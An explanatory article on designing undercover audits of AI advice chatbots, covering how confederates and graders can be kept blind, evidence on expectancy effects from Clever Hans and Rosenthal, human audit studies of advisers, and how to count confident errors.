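# Blinding confederates and graders in audits of AI advice

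## How an undercover audit of AI advice works and who can be kept blind

An undercover audit of AI advice tests the answers an AI system gives to people who appear to be its ordinary users. These people are confederates, who work for the auditors and pose as members of the public who want help with a tax bill, a rash or a cancelled flight. Other people, called graders, then score the answers. Going undercover keeps the company that runs the AI system from preparing for the test. Blinding is a separate precaution in which the auditors withhold information from their own confederates or graders that could sway what they do. It is meant to prevent the expectancy effect, a change in a result caused by what the person running or scoring the test expects to find.

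Which?, the British consumer organisation, ran something close to such an audit in September 2025. Its researchers put 40 questions on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its in-house experts marked the 228 responses. (Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions.) In its published method, Which? details the browser set-up and marking framework but does not state whether the experts knew which tool had written each answer.

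Researchers typed the questions in that case. Actors who play a part through a whole conversation are more common in medical simulations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), for instance, used 15 professional patient actors trained to present the same symptoms the same way each time. An actor's job in these simulations is much the same as a confederate's, although the simulations are not undercover because the researchers set up the AI systems themselves.

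### The steps, in order

The auditors first choose questions that have a documented right answer, such as a statutory limit or a line in a clinical guideline, and write that answer down. Some questions are designed to mislead the chatbot. Which? asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", when the yearly limit on payments into these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a medical audit that went further, with questions worded to push five chatbots towards misinformation. That is a legitimate stress test, but its error rate applies to hard questions, not to everyday use.

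The next step is to write a script that sets the confederate's opening words, the facts they may reveal, their replies to likely follow-up questions and when they should stop. A script is needed mainly when the audit involves a conversation rather than a single typed question. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), for example, patient actors played their parts in text chats of up to 20 minutes.

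The auditors then send the confederates out, ideally with a fresh account or a clean browser so that earlier chats do not affect the answers. They save each full transcript with the date and product version. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*, which explains the CHART checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems, asks researchers to report the model, the prompts and how they queried it. These details matter because the products change and the same question can get different answers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, an audit of advice on bacterial vaginosis, collected its answers over five days and warns against treating them as a stable ranking.

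Before grading begins, someone who will not be a grader removes product names, logos and telltale formatting from each transcript and gives it a random code. One person holds the key, a sealed list that links the codes to the systems. Drug trials use the same arrangement. In an example from *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, only the supplier of the treatment and placebo packages knows the codes until the trial ends.

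At least two graders then score the answers separately. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, two raters practised on about a tenth of the material, then independently scored all of it, with the answers labelled by random codes. A third, senior evaluator settled their disagreements. The audit's inter-rater reliability is how often the graders agree before anyone settles their differences.

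Last, the auditors lock the scores, unseal the key and analyse the results, though they can do most of the analysis before unsealing the key. The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, for a trial of brain-oxygen monitoring, has two statisticians separately analyse the data with the groups labelled only A and B. The team then writes two abstracts, one assuming that A is the monitored group and the other assuming that B is.

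Published workflows mostly follow this order. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which put 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain to five chatbots, lists the reference answers after the collection of responses. Writing the reference answers first seems safer, because someone who has read a fluent reply may let it shape the standard.

### Four kinds of ignorance

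A member of the audit team may be blind to the hypothesis, the source of an answer, the correct answer, or other people's scores. Hypothesis-blind members do not know what the auditors are trying to find out or which result they expect. Source-blind members do not know which system produced an answer, or whether it came from a system or a person. What the auditors can hide from someone depends on that person's job.

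| Role | Hypothesis | Source of the answer | Correct answer | Others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and script writers | No, they build the test around it | No answers exist yet | No | No scores exist yet |
| Confederates | Yes | Only behind a shared, neutral interface | Yes | Yes |
| Graders | Yes | Yes, as far as stripping works | Not if they judge right and wrong | Yes, until they finish |
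| Key-holder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Analysts | In part: they need the comparison, not the expected winner | Yes, behind code letters | Yes | No |

The source of the advice is the hardest thing to hide from confederates. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, each actor held one chat with a doctor and one with the AI system, in random order and without being told which was which. The researchers instructed both the doctor and the AI not to reveal whether they were human. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a common web interface hid which of three AI agents an actor was talking to, but the actors knew when they had a human doctor. An undercover confederate normally opens the same app as everyone else, which shows the brand on the screen. A neutral relay window would hide the brand, but the audit would then test the relay, perhaps with different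 settings from those the public gets.

Withholding the hypothesis from confederates costs little money, but a confederate who has no idea what matters will improvise badly when the conversation leaves the script. Withholding the correct answer does little harm, because real users don't know it either. It helps when the question contains a planted mistake, because confederates who haven't noticed the mistake can't hint at it. Auditors should debrief confederates who don't know the correct answer, in case any of them later follow the AI's advice themselves.

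Graders differ because they can hardly mark an answer wrong without knowing the right one. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, the five raters scored factuality without a verified reference answer, so the paper treats the result only as perceived accuracy.

Hiding where an answer came from can remove part of what graders need to assess. The raters in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* had to score how transparent the answers were about their sources, so the researchers left the citation links in. The researchers acknowledged that the presentation might have revealed the chatbot's identity, but nobody tested whether it had. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* randomized the order of the material for the 20 doctors who assessed its consultations.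 Random ordering is worth doing for other reasons, but it does not by itself hide who is speaking.

Graders can also be source-blind without being hypothesis-blind. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, two oncologists took a training course that opened with the purpose and specific aims of the research, then scored answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Such a briefing probably helps graders apply the scale as intended, and auditors lose that benefit if they withhold the purpose. Keeping graders from seeing each other's scores has much smaller drawbacks. It takes some discipline and a third person to settle disputes.

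Blinding is harder when the same person serves as confederate and grader. The actors in the video-consultation study, for example, also rated the quality of each conversation they had just held. A confederate who grades still knows everything they learned in the chat, even if the auditors later remove it from the transcript.

### Why "double-blind" tells a reader little

The word comes from medicine, where its meaning has never settled. Lang and Stroup (2020) collected evidence of this in *Who knew?*. When 91 physicians were asked which groups are blind in a double-blind trial, they gave 17 different combinations, and 25 textbooks gave nine. Of 83 published trials labelled double-blind, 41 did not identify any blinded group. Practice varies too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a survey of 200 "double blind" trials that found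 18 combinations of groups actually blinded. In about one in five of those trials, the researchers had not blinded the participants, the healthcare providers or the data collectors. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, trial investigators who were asked what they meant by the term gave 15 working definitions, and typically believed their own was the most common.

Those counts cover only who was blind, not what they were blind to. A drug trial nearly always hides which treatment the patient got, but an audit of advice can hide any of four facts. Suppose "double-blind" means that confederates and graders are each blind to at least one of them. Confederates can then be blind in 15 ways, one for each combination of one or more facts. Graders who must know the correct answer can be blind in seven. An audit could therefore truthfully be called double-blind under 105 different arrangements,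 including one in which the confederates do not know the correct answers, the graders do not see each other's scores, and everybody knows which system the auditors hope to catch out.

Lang and Stroup would drop the term "double-blind" and print a "Who Knew" table instead. For each group, the table lists what information the researchers withheld, how they withheld it and whether it stayed hidden. It also notes anyone who had two roles. The same table would suit an audit. Without one, a writer can still call an audit "double-blind" if both confederates and graders are blind, provided the writer says what they are blind to.

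### What counts as a confident error

The most important failure to count in these audits is the confident error, which is false or harmful advice given without a warning or sign of doubt that fits the risk. Identifying one requires judging both whether the advice is wrong and how confidently the answer states it. Invented answers to the question about the ISA allowance can illustrate all four combinations.

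| | Stated as certain | Stated with fitting doubt or warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "The limit is £20,000, so £5,000 of your money has to go elsewhere." | "I believe the limit is £20,000, not £25,000. Check the official figure before you pay in." |
| **Wrong** | "Put the full £25,000 into a stocks and shares ISA." | "£25,000 may be this year's limit, but I am not certain. Confirm it before you move any money." |

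Only the answer at the bottom left is a confident error. The answer beside it is just as wrong, but it prompts the reader to look up the figure before any harm is done.

Advice can also be harmful without containing a false statement. Which? objected when Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder over bad work, because the customer could end up in breach of contract. Graders also need a rule for applying "fits the risk." If every answer ends with the same line advising the reader to consult a professional, readers can't use that line to tell which advice is risky. Which? asked its experts to look for clear and unequivocal warnings alongside the advice.

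Recording the two judgements separately lets an audit count the answers that were both wrong and confidently worded. Which? had its experts mark accuracy and warnings as separate items but then combined them, with relevance, clarity and usefulness, into one score out of 100, so the total doesn't show that count. The dental study kept factuality, confidence of tone and hedging separate. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) quotes the researchers behind the audit that CIDRAP covered as describing "authoritative-sounding but potentially flawed responses", a phrase that also contains two claims, one about tone and one about possible flaws.

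Expectations probably affect some of these judgements more than others. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that blinding matters most for outcomes with some subjectivity, such as pain, and is unlikely to matter for deaths. Checking £25,000 against a published limit is close to objective, but deciding whether "may be" expresses enough doubt for the sum at stake is more subjective.

### An invented audit

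In a made-up example, two AI advisers, Alder and Birch, answer questions from the public about money, health and consumer law. The auditors suspect that Alder makes more confident errors. They prepare 100 questions with documented answers and hire four confederates. Each confederate puts 25 of the questions to both advisers, in random order, so that a chatty or careless confederate affects both alike. Two graders each read all 200 transcripts and make both judgements on every one, for a total of 800 judgements. Each adviser gives 100 answers, so adding or removing one confident error changes its confident-error rate by one percentage point.

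The suspicion about Alder could enter at many places:

- Whoever picks the questions may favour subjects on which Alder is known to stumble.
- The script may invite the mistake, for instance by having the confederate sound sure of a false premise.
- A confederate may press Alder with one more follow-up, or accept Birch's first reply and close the window.
- When a session goes oddly, someone has to decide whether to run it again. That person may repeat the surprising results and keep the expected ones.
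- The person stripping the transcripts may leave a telltale phrase in Alder's answers and catch the equivalent in Birch's.
- A grader who recognises Alder, or thinks so, may read a mild caveat as no caveat.
- The person who settles disputes between the graders has the same opportunity, and sees only the borderline answers.
- An analyst who knows which column is Alder's can choose, after seeing the numbers, how to treat refusals and half-answers.

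Blinding the confederates and graders covers only some of these steps. Other people choose the questions, write the script, strip identifying details and analyze the results, so an audit could blind both groups and still be biased against Alder from the first draft of its question list.

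## The case for blinding both confederates and graders

People who know what a test is supposed to show can unknowingly help produce that result. Asking them to be fair does little good if they can't see where they are unfair, so it is safer not to tell them the expected result.

The case for blinding applies to confederates and graders separately, because either group can produce the same false result. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two made-up advisers, each really give ten confident errors in 100 answers. If confederates who suspect Alder push it a little harder, they may draw four more confident errors from it. Blinded graders will then correctly count 14 confident errors for Alder and 10 for Birch. If the confederates instead treat both advisers alike, but graders who recognise Alder overlook the warnings on four of its wrong answers, the count is again 14 to 10. Nobody could tell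 from the totals which group caused the gap. Asking more questions wouldn't remove it either, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias shared across a group.

How often expectations do this is a factual matter, and psychologists have studied it for more than a century.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in him completely. The psychologist Carl Stumpf examined the horse and ruled out deliberate signalling. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the later tests that explained the performance.

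Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. He alternated the two kinds so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse. To test reading, he held up number cards that only Hans could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 tests, and in 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. To test arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right, and 29 out of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the totals.

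Hans was watching the questioner. In 102 tests with large blinders, he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof after asking a question, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk. The questioners made these movements involuntarily, and even visitors who watched Pfungst closely never noticed him making them.

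Pfungst hid only the correct answer from the questioners. He asked most of the questions himself and knew what he was investigating, yet the horse still failed when he didn't know the answer. That supports keeping the correct answers from confederates. A confederate who knows the ISA limit may hesitate over "£25,000" or ask "are you sure?" at a moment that helps the AI.

He also took precautions with the people who recorded the results. To check that the head movement came before the horse stopped, one observer timed the questioner and another timed the horse. The questioner kept the chosen number to himself until the test was over, so that it couldn't influence the timekeepers. Von Osten and another regular questioner, a Mr Schillings, didn't know that anyone was timing their head movements. Pfungst had told them that the measurements were of the horse's tapping speed, a cover story of the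 kind that undercover audits now use.

When Pfungst asked Hans for the weekday of various dates, the horse got 4 out of 14 right. The keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four. Hans failed completely with more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out. In an audit, an informed supervisor sitting beside a blinded confederate could cue them in the same way.

The other failure involved blinders that were too small. In 108 tests with these blinders, observers were sure in only 25 that Hans could not see the questioner, and they could not decide in another 39. Von Osten had counted the doubtful cases as unseen. By that method, Hans would have been right in about half of the tests in which he supposedly couldn't see the questioner, which would have suggested that he could think. Unreliable blinding can be worse than none, because people trust the result more.

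### Bright rats, dull rats and neutral faces

Pfungst studied one horse, but the psychologist Robert Rosenthal later assigned different expectations to experimenters so that he could compare groups. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) presented their experiment as the first systematic test of whether experimenters can get the data they expect or want from their subjects. By Rosenthal's later account, 12 psychology students each received five laboratory rats of the same strain. He told six students that their rats came from stock bred to be good at running a maze, and the other six that theirs came from poor stock.

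The supposedly bright rats did almost twice as well, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018). Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, reviews this work and a second rat study, and gives probabilities of .01 and .02 that differences so large would arise by chance. Students who believed their rats were bright said they had handled them more, and more gently. All the students had good reason to want fast learners, because a successful rat let them finish the exercise and move on, but those who expected dull rats still got dull performances. When Rosenthal revealed the deception, the students with supposedly dull rats said he had cleverly fooled the other students, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

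Rosenthal's photograph experiments are closer to an audit because the subjects were people and the experimenters read from a script. Subjects looked at magazine photographs of faces and rated how successful each person was, from −10 to +10. Most people would have placed the faces near the middle. Rosenthal and his colleagues told half the experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and the other half about −5. Both groups read identical instructions aloud. In each of three experiments, which together involved 30 experimenters and about 375 subjects, the lowest average obtained by any experimenter expecting high ratings was above the highest average obtained by any experimenter expecting low ones.

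The effect occurred even when experimenters used identical words, so something else must have carried it. In one of the experiments that Rosenthal reviews, Kermit Fode put some experimenters behind screens and had others stay silent. Tone of voice seemed to be enough to produce the effect, although visible cues made it much larger. The effect was already present on the first photograph, before the experimenter could have nodded at any answer. Rosenthal concluded that researchers should look at the short period when an experimenter greets the subject, offers a seat and reads the instructions. A typed conversation removes tone and gesture, so whether expectations still reach an AI system depends mainly on the wording.

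Rosenthal also found that experimenters made few recording and arithmetic errors, but those who influenced their subjects most tended to make more and larger errors in favour of their hypothesis. He avoided the problem by calculating the results himself from the raw data. The equivalent in an audit is a separate grader who works from the full transcript.

Knowing the expected result can also push people the other way. Among 36 experimenters who received little or no pay and no explicit instruction to influence anyone, the typical correlation between the results they expected and those they obtained was .43. Among 30 others, who were offered larger incentives or told more openly to get a particular result, it was −.21. Rosenthal thought that some of them may have wanted to show that nobody could influence them, and that others may have overcorrected in trying to be honest. An auditor who tells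 the confederates about the suspicion and appeals to their integrity therefore can't assume that any remaining error will count against Alder. The confederates might overcorrect in Alder's favour, and the size of that correction would be just as hard to know.

### Not telling people may not be enough

Bias persisted when Rosenthal tried the obvious remedy of employing assistants who didn't know the hypothesis. Fourteen experimenters first ran the photograph task with high or low expectations. Each then hired and trained two assistants, who ran their own subjects. The assistants' instructions did not include the expected ratings, but their results were still biased in the same direction as those of the experimenter who hired them. The correlation between an experimenter's bias and that of their two assistants was .67.

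In an audit, the person who trains the confederates should therefore be blind to the hypothesis too. If that is impractical, a recorded briefing seems better than a live one, because the auditors can check it for hints and every confederate gets the same version. The same applies to training graders, who can infer a lot about an auditor's views from a sigh at one practice transcript.

Confederates can also form a hypothesis even if nobody gives them one. In another of Rosenthal's experiments, 12 experimenters each tested six people, and for some experimenters the first two were accomplices who gave ratings that fitted or contradicted the expectation. The later ratings, from people who didn't know about the accomplices, moved in the direction of the early ones. A confederate who gets two terrible answers from Alder in the morning may therefore expect bad answers from it in the afternoon. Randomizing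 the order of the advisers and giving each confederate fewer sessions would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### How well the effect has held up

Much of this evidence came from one research group using student experimenters and an odd task. Rosenthal could test for the effect in 12 of the group's 20 studies and found it to some degree in all 12, although the weakest fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. He also cites a thesis by Ursula Ekren in which eight experimenters gave an intelligence test to 32 people, and the experimenters' expectations made no difference. Rosenthal doubted that these experimenters had noticed the expectations they were meant to hold. He may be right, but almost any negative result could be explained away like this.

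*Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect* (1968), by Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver, is the best-known criticism of the experimenter bias effect. It reviewed 31 studies and concluded that most had not clearly demonstrated the effect. Barber and Silver also thought that some experimenters might have misjudged or misrecorded what their subjects did, which would bias the data without any influence on the subjects. This is a serious objection to Rosenthal's theory of subtle communication but a much weaker one to blinding in audits, because an auditor should not use people who misrecord answers in the expected direction as informed graders.

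Rosenthal and Donald Rubin replied with much more evidence in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects* (1978), which combined 345 studies. They found the effect far more often than chance would explain, but its size depended heavily on the type of study. It was large in experiments on animal learning and small in laboratory interviews. A confederate's conversation is much more like an interview than a rat experiment, so the famous rat result probably exaggerates the effect an auditor should expect.

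In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Stéphane Doyen and colleagues separated what the experimenter believed from what had actually happened to the subject. They tried to repeat a well-known finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Infrared sensors timed the walk, and at first the words had no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. This time, people who had read the words walked more slowly, but only when the experimenter expected them to. Biased timing by the experimenters can't explain this result, because the sensors did the timing.

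In *The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming* (2018), Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey independently varied the cue participants received and the cue the experimenter believed they had received. Across four experiments, the experimenter's belief changed how participants behaved, but the cue itself did not. Participants' impressions of the experimenter also depended on that belief, which suggests that the experimenters had behaved differently during the short conversation beforehand.

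These experiments meet Barber and Silver's objection better than the early work did. They still involve two people in a room, and they can't establish how large the effect would be in an audit. They support blinding mainly by showing that the experimenters' beliefs produced an effect that an unblinded researcher would have attributed to something else.

### Testers who know what they are testing for

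Undercover audits of people had this problem decades before anyone audited chatbots. In a paired test for discrimination, two testers who differ only in, say, race apply for the same job or ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare how the employer or landlord treated them. In *The Urban Institute Audit Studies* (1993), James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that testers in hiring studies who knew the study was about discrimination could, consciously or not, help to produce it. A tester who expects a rejection may seem guarded or less keen, and the employer may respond to that.

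The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes two 1974 experiments by Word and colleagues on the effects of an interviewer's manner. In the first, white interviewers sat further from black applicants than from white ones, made more speech errors and ended the interviews sooner. In the second, the researchers trained white interviewers to treat some white applicants this coldly. Those applicants also moved further away, made more speech errors and performed worse, and judges rated them less adequate for the job. A tester's manner could plausibly affect an employer in a similar way.

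The graders in the first experiment were partly blind. They scored the interviewers from behind one-way mirrors and could see each applicant's race, so they couldn't be blind to the comparison. But they didn't know the hypothesis, and they mostly recorded distance, time and speech errors. The National Research Council considers the scoring fairly unbiased for these reasons, and because a second study in which interviewers acted out the recorded behaviours produced the expected results. Similarly, if graders are bound to recognise a chatbot's style, an auditor can still avoid telling them which chatbot is under suspicion. This gives less protection against bias when the scoring is more subjective, as it is with warnings.

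*Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995) kept its testers blind to the purpose of the study. Ayres and Siegelman sent testers of different races and sexes to bargain at Chicago-area car dealerships using the same script. They told the testers that the study was about how dealers negotiate, but did not mention discrimination or that another tester would visit the same dealership. Dealers still quoted white men lower prices than they quoted black or female testers. Because the testers were blinded, it is much harder to attribute the gap to testers who were looking for discrimination.

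The cover story was also true, though incomplete. Believing they are studying negotiation gives testers a reason to follow the script closely and record the offers carefully. Without an explanation, they would probably invent one. For confederates in an AI audit, "we want to know how these services answer everyday questions" would serve the same purpose.

### The audit of financial advisers

The nearest human equivalent to an audit of AI advice is *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar, 2010), which sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the Boston area. The auditors posed as clients who wanted help with their retirement savings. They made 284 visits between April and August 2008, when the financial crisis forced the study to end early.

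The researchers wanted to know whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes or go along with them, particularly when a mistake earns the adviser fees. They randomly assigned each auditor one of four portfolios:

- In the returns-chasing portfolio, 30% was in a fund for a single industry that had done well the year before, and the auditor asked for more of the same.
- In the company-stock portfolio, 30% was in shares of the auditor's supposed employer.
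- The index-fund portfolio was a diversified mix of cheap funds, close to what textbooks recommend.
- The cash portfolio was money in a certificate of deposit, and the auditor expressed no views about how to invest it.

Random assignment stopped the more persuasive or more sceptical auditors from choosing the portfolio that suited them. Each auditor presented only one of the four portfolios. Mullainathan and colleagues did this to avoid confusion and retraining, but it also helps with blinding. An auditor who has only presented an index-fund portfolio can't compare advisers' reactions to it with their reactions to a returns-chasing portfolio, and so is less likely to guess that the study is designed to make that comparison.

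Giving each auditor only one portfolio removes the safeguard in the invented audit, where each confederate questions both advisers. A chatty auditor then affects the results for only one portfolio, so the researchers need enough auditors in each group for such differences to even out. An AI audit that gave each confederate only one adviser would likewise improve the blinding but make the comparison less clean.

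A specialist firm recruited the auditors and arranged their visits, so the researchers had to blind the firm too. They told it, truthfully, that the study would assess the quality of the market for financial advice. They also said that the portfolios differed so that advisers wouldn't become suspicious, which left out the main reason. Because neither the firm nor the auditors knew why those particular portfolios had been chosen, the researchers call the study "double-blind" in a footnote. Lang and Stroup would want them to spell out what they mean by the term.

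The researchers put as much effort into controlling the auditors' conduct as into keeping them blind. Auditors took an online course in basic finance, attended a training session by video and sat a short test, which about 10% failed. They followed a general script but answered truthfully about things like their marital status, so that they could talk naturally. After each visit they had 24 hours to complete a multiple-choice exit survey, and they were paid only once they had completed it. The researchers dropped one auditor who didn't complete the surveys in time. Auditors also sent in the adviser's business card so that the firm could call some advisers to confirm the visits.

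The advisers gave poor advice by the researchers' standard. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in 142 of the 284 visits and index funds in only 21. They were about 28 percentage points less likely to encourage the index-fund strategy than the returns-chasing one, after adjustment for the auditor's age and income and the month of the visit.

Those figures come largely from the auditors themselves. In the exit survey, each auditor ticked a box, from memory and notes, to record whether the adviser had encouraged more of the existing strategy, suggested leaving it alone or discouraged it. The researchers separately coded any written recommendations that the auditors passed on. But for most of what happened in the meeting, the auditor was both confederate and grader, playing the client and then recording what the adviser had said. An auditor who guessed the study's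 purpose could have steered the conversation and then misremembered it, so blinding the auditors protected both the conversation and the grading.

An audit of AI advice can avoid this by having someone else grade the saved transcripts. The financial study is good evidence that auditors can withhold a hypothesis from a large field operation. We can't estimate from it how much separate blind graders would have added, since it mostly didn't use them.

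It is also hard to know whether the auditors guessed the study's purpose. In 200 of the 284 visits, they said they would go back to the same adviser with their own money, which would be surprising if they were looking for self-interested advice. But the researchers had some auditors ask about fees, say they seemed high and request an explanation, and anyone given that script could guess that the researchers were interested in fees. The researchers and their staff also took part in the video training, and Rosenthal's experiment with hired assistants gives some reason to worry that this influenced the auditors. Asking each auditor at the end what they thought the study was for would be an easy way to find out.

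### What the Alberta tool asks for

Assessors of medical chatbot studies have started to treat blind graders as a basic requirement. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for judging the risk of bias in studies where people evaluate answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. Its nine headings cover the questions, the reference answers, the model's answers, the evaluators and the outcomes. The assessor rates the risk under each heading as low, high or unclear.

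One of the nine headings, the blinding of evaluators, covers what the researchers did to hide the source of each answer from the people scoring it, and whether those measures worked. Ye and colleagues suggest asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI-generated answers, because a language model's style can give it away even after someone has removed its name. Without this check, a reader can't tell whether graders who saw no label still knew the source.

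The tool has reasonable support for something so new. A panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and patients, rated the draft items, and most of the panel then met to settle the wording. Four physicians tried the tool on 16 published studies without special training, with two of them rating each study separately. They agreed on 86.1% of ratings. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, above the researchers' preset minimum of 0.60. Sixteen studies is a small sample, and the physicians' agreement shows that different people can apply the form in the same way, not that studies with better ratings give more accurate results.

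The tool is stricter on blinding than much of the research it will assess. Ye and colleagues cite a review of 137 chatbot studies which found that researchers often described safeguards such as blind evaluators poorly or left them out. They leave the overall verdict to the assessor, but say that in most cases one high-risk rating would probably make the whole study high risk. A study with excellent questions and reference answers could therefore be rated high risk overall because its graders knew which chatbot they were marking.

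The tool supports only half of the case for blinding both groups, because it has no item on blinding the people who ask the questions. Its guidance is to report the exact wording of any prompts and keep them the same throughout testing. That is sensible when someone pastes questions into a chatbot and has little room to influence the answer, but less adequate for a 20-minute conversation. An audit could satisfy the tool's item on blinding even if its confederates know which adviser is under suspicion and what it is supposed to get wrong.

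## The case for fixed wording, objective criteria or informed experts instead

Someone who accepts all of Rosenthal's evidence can still doubt that blinding is the right response, because keeping people ignorant is difficult and can make them worse at their jobs. Fixed wording stops a confederate from changing the question, and objective criteria leave a grader almost nothing to decide, so either could know the hypothesis and do little harm. Another view is that some audits need testers who know exactly what they are looking for, because a specialist will find dangers that a blinded confederate would miss.

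### Taking the tester out

Heckman and Siegelman objected that testers in hiring audits could help to produce the discrimination they expected. A correspondence study avoids this by sending employers written applications instead of people, so no tester can affect the result by seeming guarded or less keen. The researchers vary a chosen detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race or a graduation date that suggests their age, and compare the replies.

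A person can still bias the test one step earlier. Lahey and Beasley (2016) point out in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* that someone who puts the applications together by hand, or decides which employer gets each one, may subconsciously depart from random assignment. They recommend having a computer generate the applications at random. An AI audit can go further and let software pick the question, decide which adviser gets it first, send the text and save the reply. Then, even if the person who started the program suspects Alder, the suspicion can't affect the conversation.

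The method suits chatbots better than employers. An employer who receives several invented applications may compare them directly or form a wrong idea of who is applying. Four strong fake applications could also harm a firm with only about twenty qualified applicants. An AI adviser opened in a clean session, with any memory feature switched off, has no record of earlier sessions, so auditors can send it the same words hundreds of times. Repetition is useful because the answers vary. Solomon and Laye (2025), in *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model artificial intelligence chatbots*, measured test-retest reliability, the consistency of answers when the same question is asked again.

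Auditors don't have to write the questions themselves. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, took 15 search terms about tight foreskin from Google Trends and submitted them unchanged to four chatbots. This prevents a tester from adding a leading phrase, although the 15 terms were chosen from 25 candidates, and that choice could still affect the results.

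An auditor who repeats one text learns little about how the AI responds to others. Early correspondence studies often had only a few templates, perhaps eight, and Lahey and Beasley warn that such results apply only to applicants like the ones in the templates. Suppose that Birch always gets ten particular questions wrong out of 100 and always gets the rest right. An auditor who sends a single question from the 100 over and over will report an error rate of 0% or 100%, while an auditor who sends each question once will find the true rate of 10%. It is better to vary the wording between sessions by a rule and let nobody change it during the test. A program could draw the sum of money, the spelling and the user's degree of worry at random from lists the auditors wrote beforehand. The auditors could then see which of those features made errors more likely.

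The main drawback of fixed wording is that the audit can't follow what happens after the first reply. In a hiring study that reply is usually a call-back, and Lahey and Beasley say that researchers don't know how often, on average, call-backs turn into job offers. Jobs that people mostly get by walking in or through contacts are hard to test this way. The problem is probably worse for advice, because a fixed text can't answer an adviser's questions. An adviser might sensibly respond to the £25,000 question by asking whether the user has already paid into another ISA this year. The auditors must then either grade that question as if it were the advice or send a prepared reply that may not fit.

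Auditors can script replies to the most likely questions, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly. If the adviser could respond in any of three ways at each of four turns, the script would need 3⁴ = 81 routes. Some errors may also appear only when a user mentions a second symptom late in the conversation or complains that the first answer was too cautious.

One compromise is to keep the opening message identical, grade the first reply separately, and then let a confederate continue the conversation. If Alder does worse on the first reply, the confederates' manner can't be the reason. If it does worse only afterwards, the auditors should check the confederates' messages before blaming Alder.

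### Leaving the graders less to decide

Fixed wording does not limit graders' discretion. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, reduced that discretion by counting only failures that anyone could identify from a list of the recommended products. In 2018 and 2019, they sent undercover clients on 463 visits to 65 local financial advisory firms in Hong Kong. They called the advice "undiversified" if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in two companies, and "home-biased" if the adviser recommended only local securities. Clients received undiversified advice in 38.4% of visits and home-biased advice in 38.9%.

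The rules come from financial theory. Shares in one company carry risks specific to that company. Investors earn no extra return for taking those risks because they could remove them by holding a basket of shares. Even a client who wants a lot of risk would do better with a basket of volatile shares. A grader therefore doesn't need to know what the client wanted or whether the adviser seemed competent.

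Bhattacharya and colleagues had reason not to ask the clients how good the advice was. They cite evidence that financial advisers spend less time with women than with men and offer women fewer products, yet women report being more satisfied.

A grader with such a rule would struggle to reach the wrong verdict even if they knew the hypothesis and the adviser's name. Auditors could write many similar rules for AI advice. For instance, they could check whether the answer gives the £20,000 limit or tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

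But the Hong Kong study can't show that objective criteria work without blinding, because the researchers used both. They didn't tell the undercover clients their research question, or the market research firm that hired and trained the clients. Each client also played the same character on every visit, with a fixed level of confidence, appetite for risk and interest in investing abroad. The script included lines to signal each trait, which the clients worked into a natural conversation.

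This caution was sensible because the rules depended on the accuracy of the clients' records, which they entered in an online questionnaire within 24 hours of each visit. If a client forgot the one fund among three recommendations, the analysis could classify diversified advice as undiversified.

The results also depended on how hard the clients pressed for an answer. In 30% of visits the adviser recommended no specific product, and the researchers counted all of these as free of both faults. A client who didn't press for a specific product would therefore make the advisers look better. About a third of the way through, the market research firm fired two people for not probing enough.

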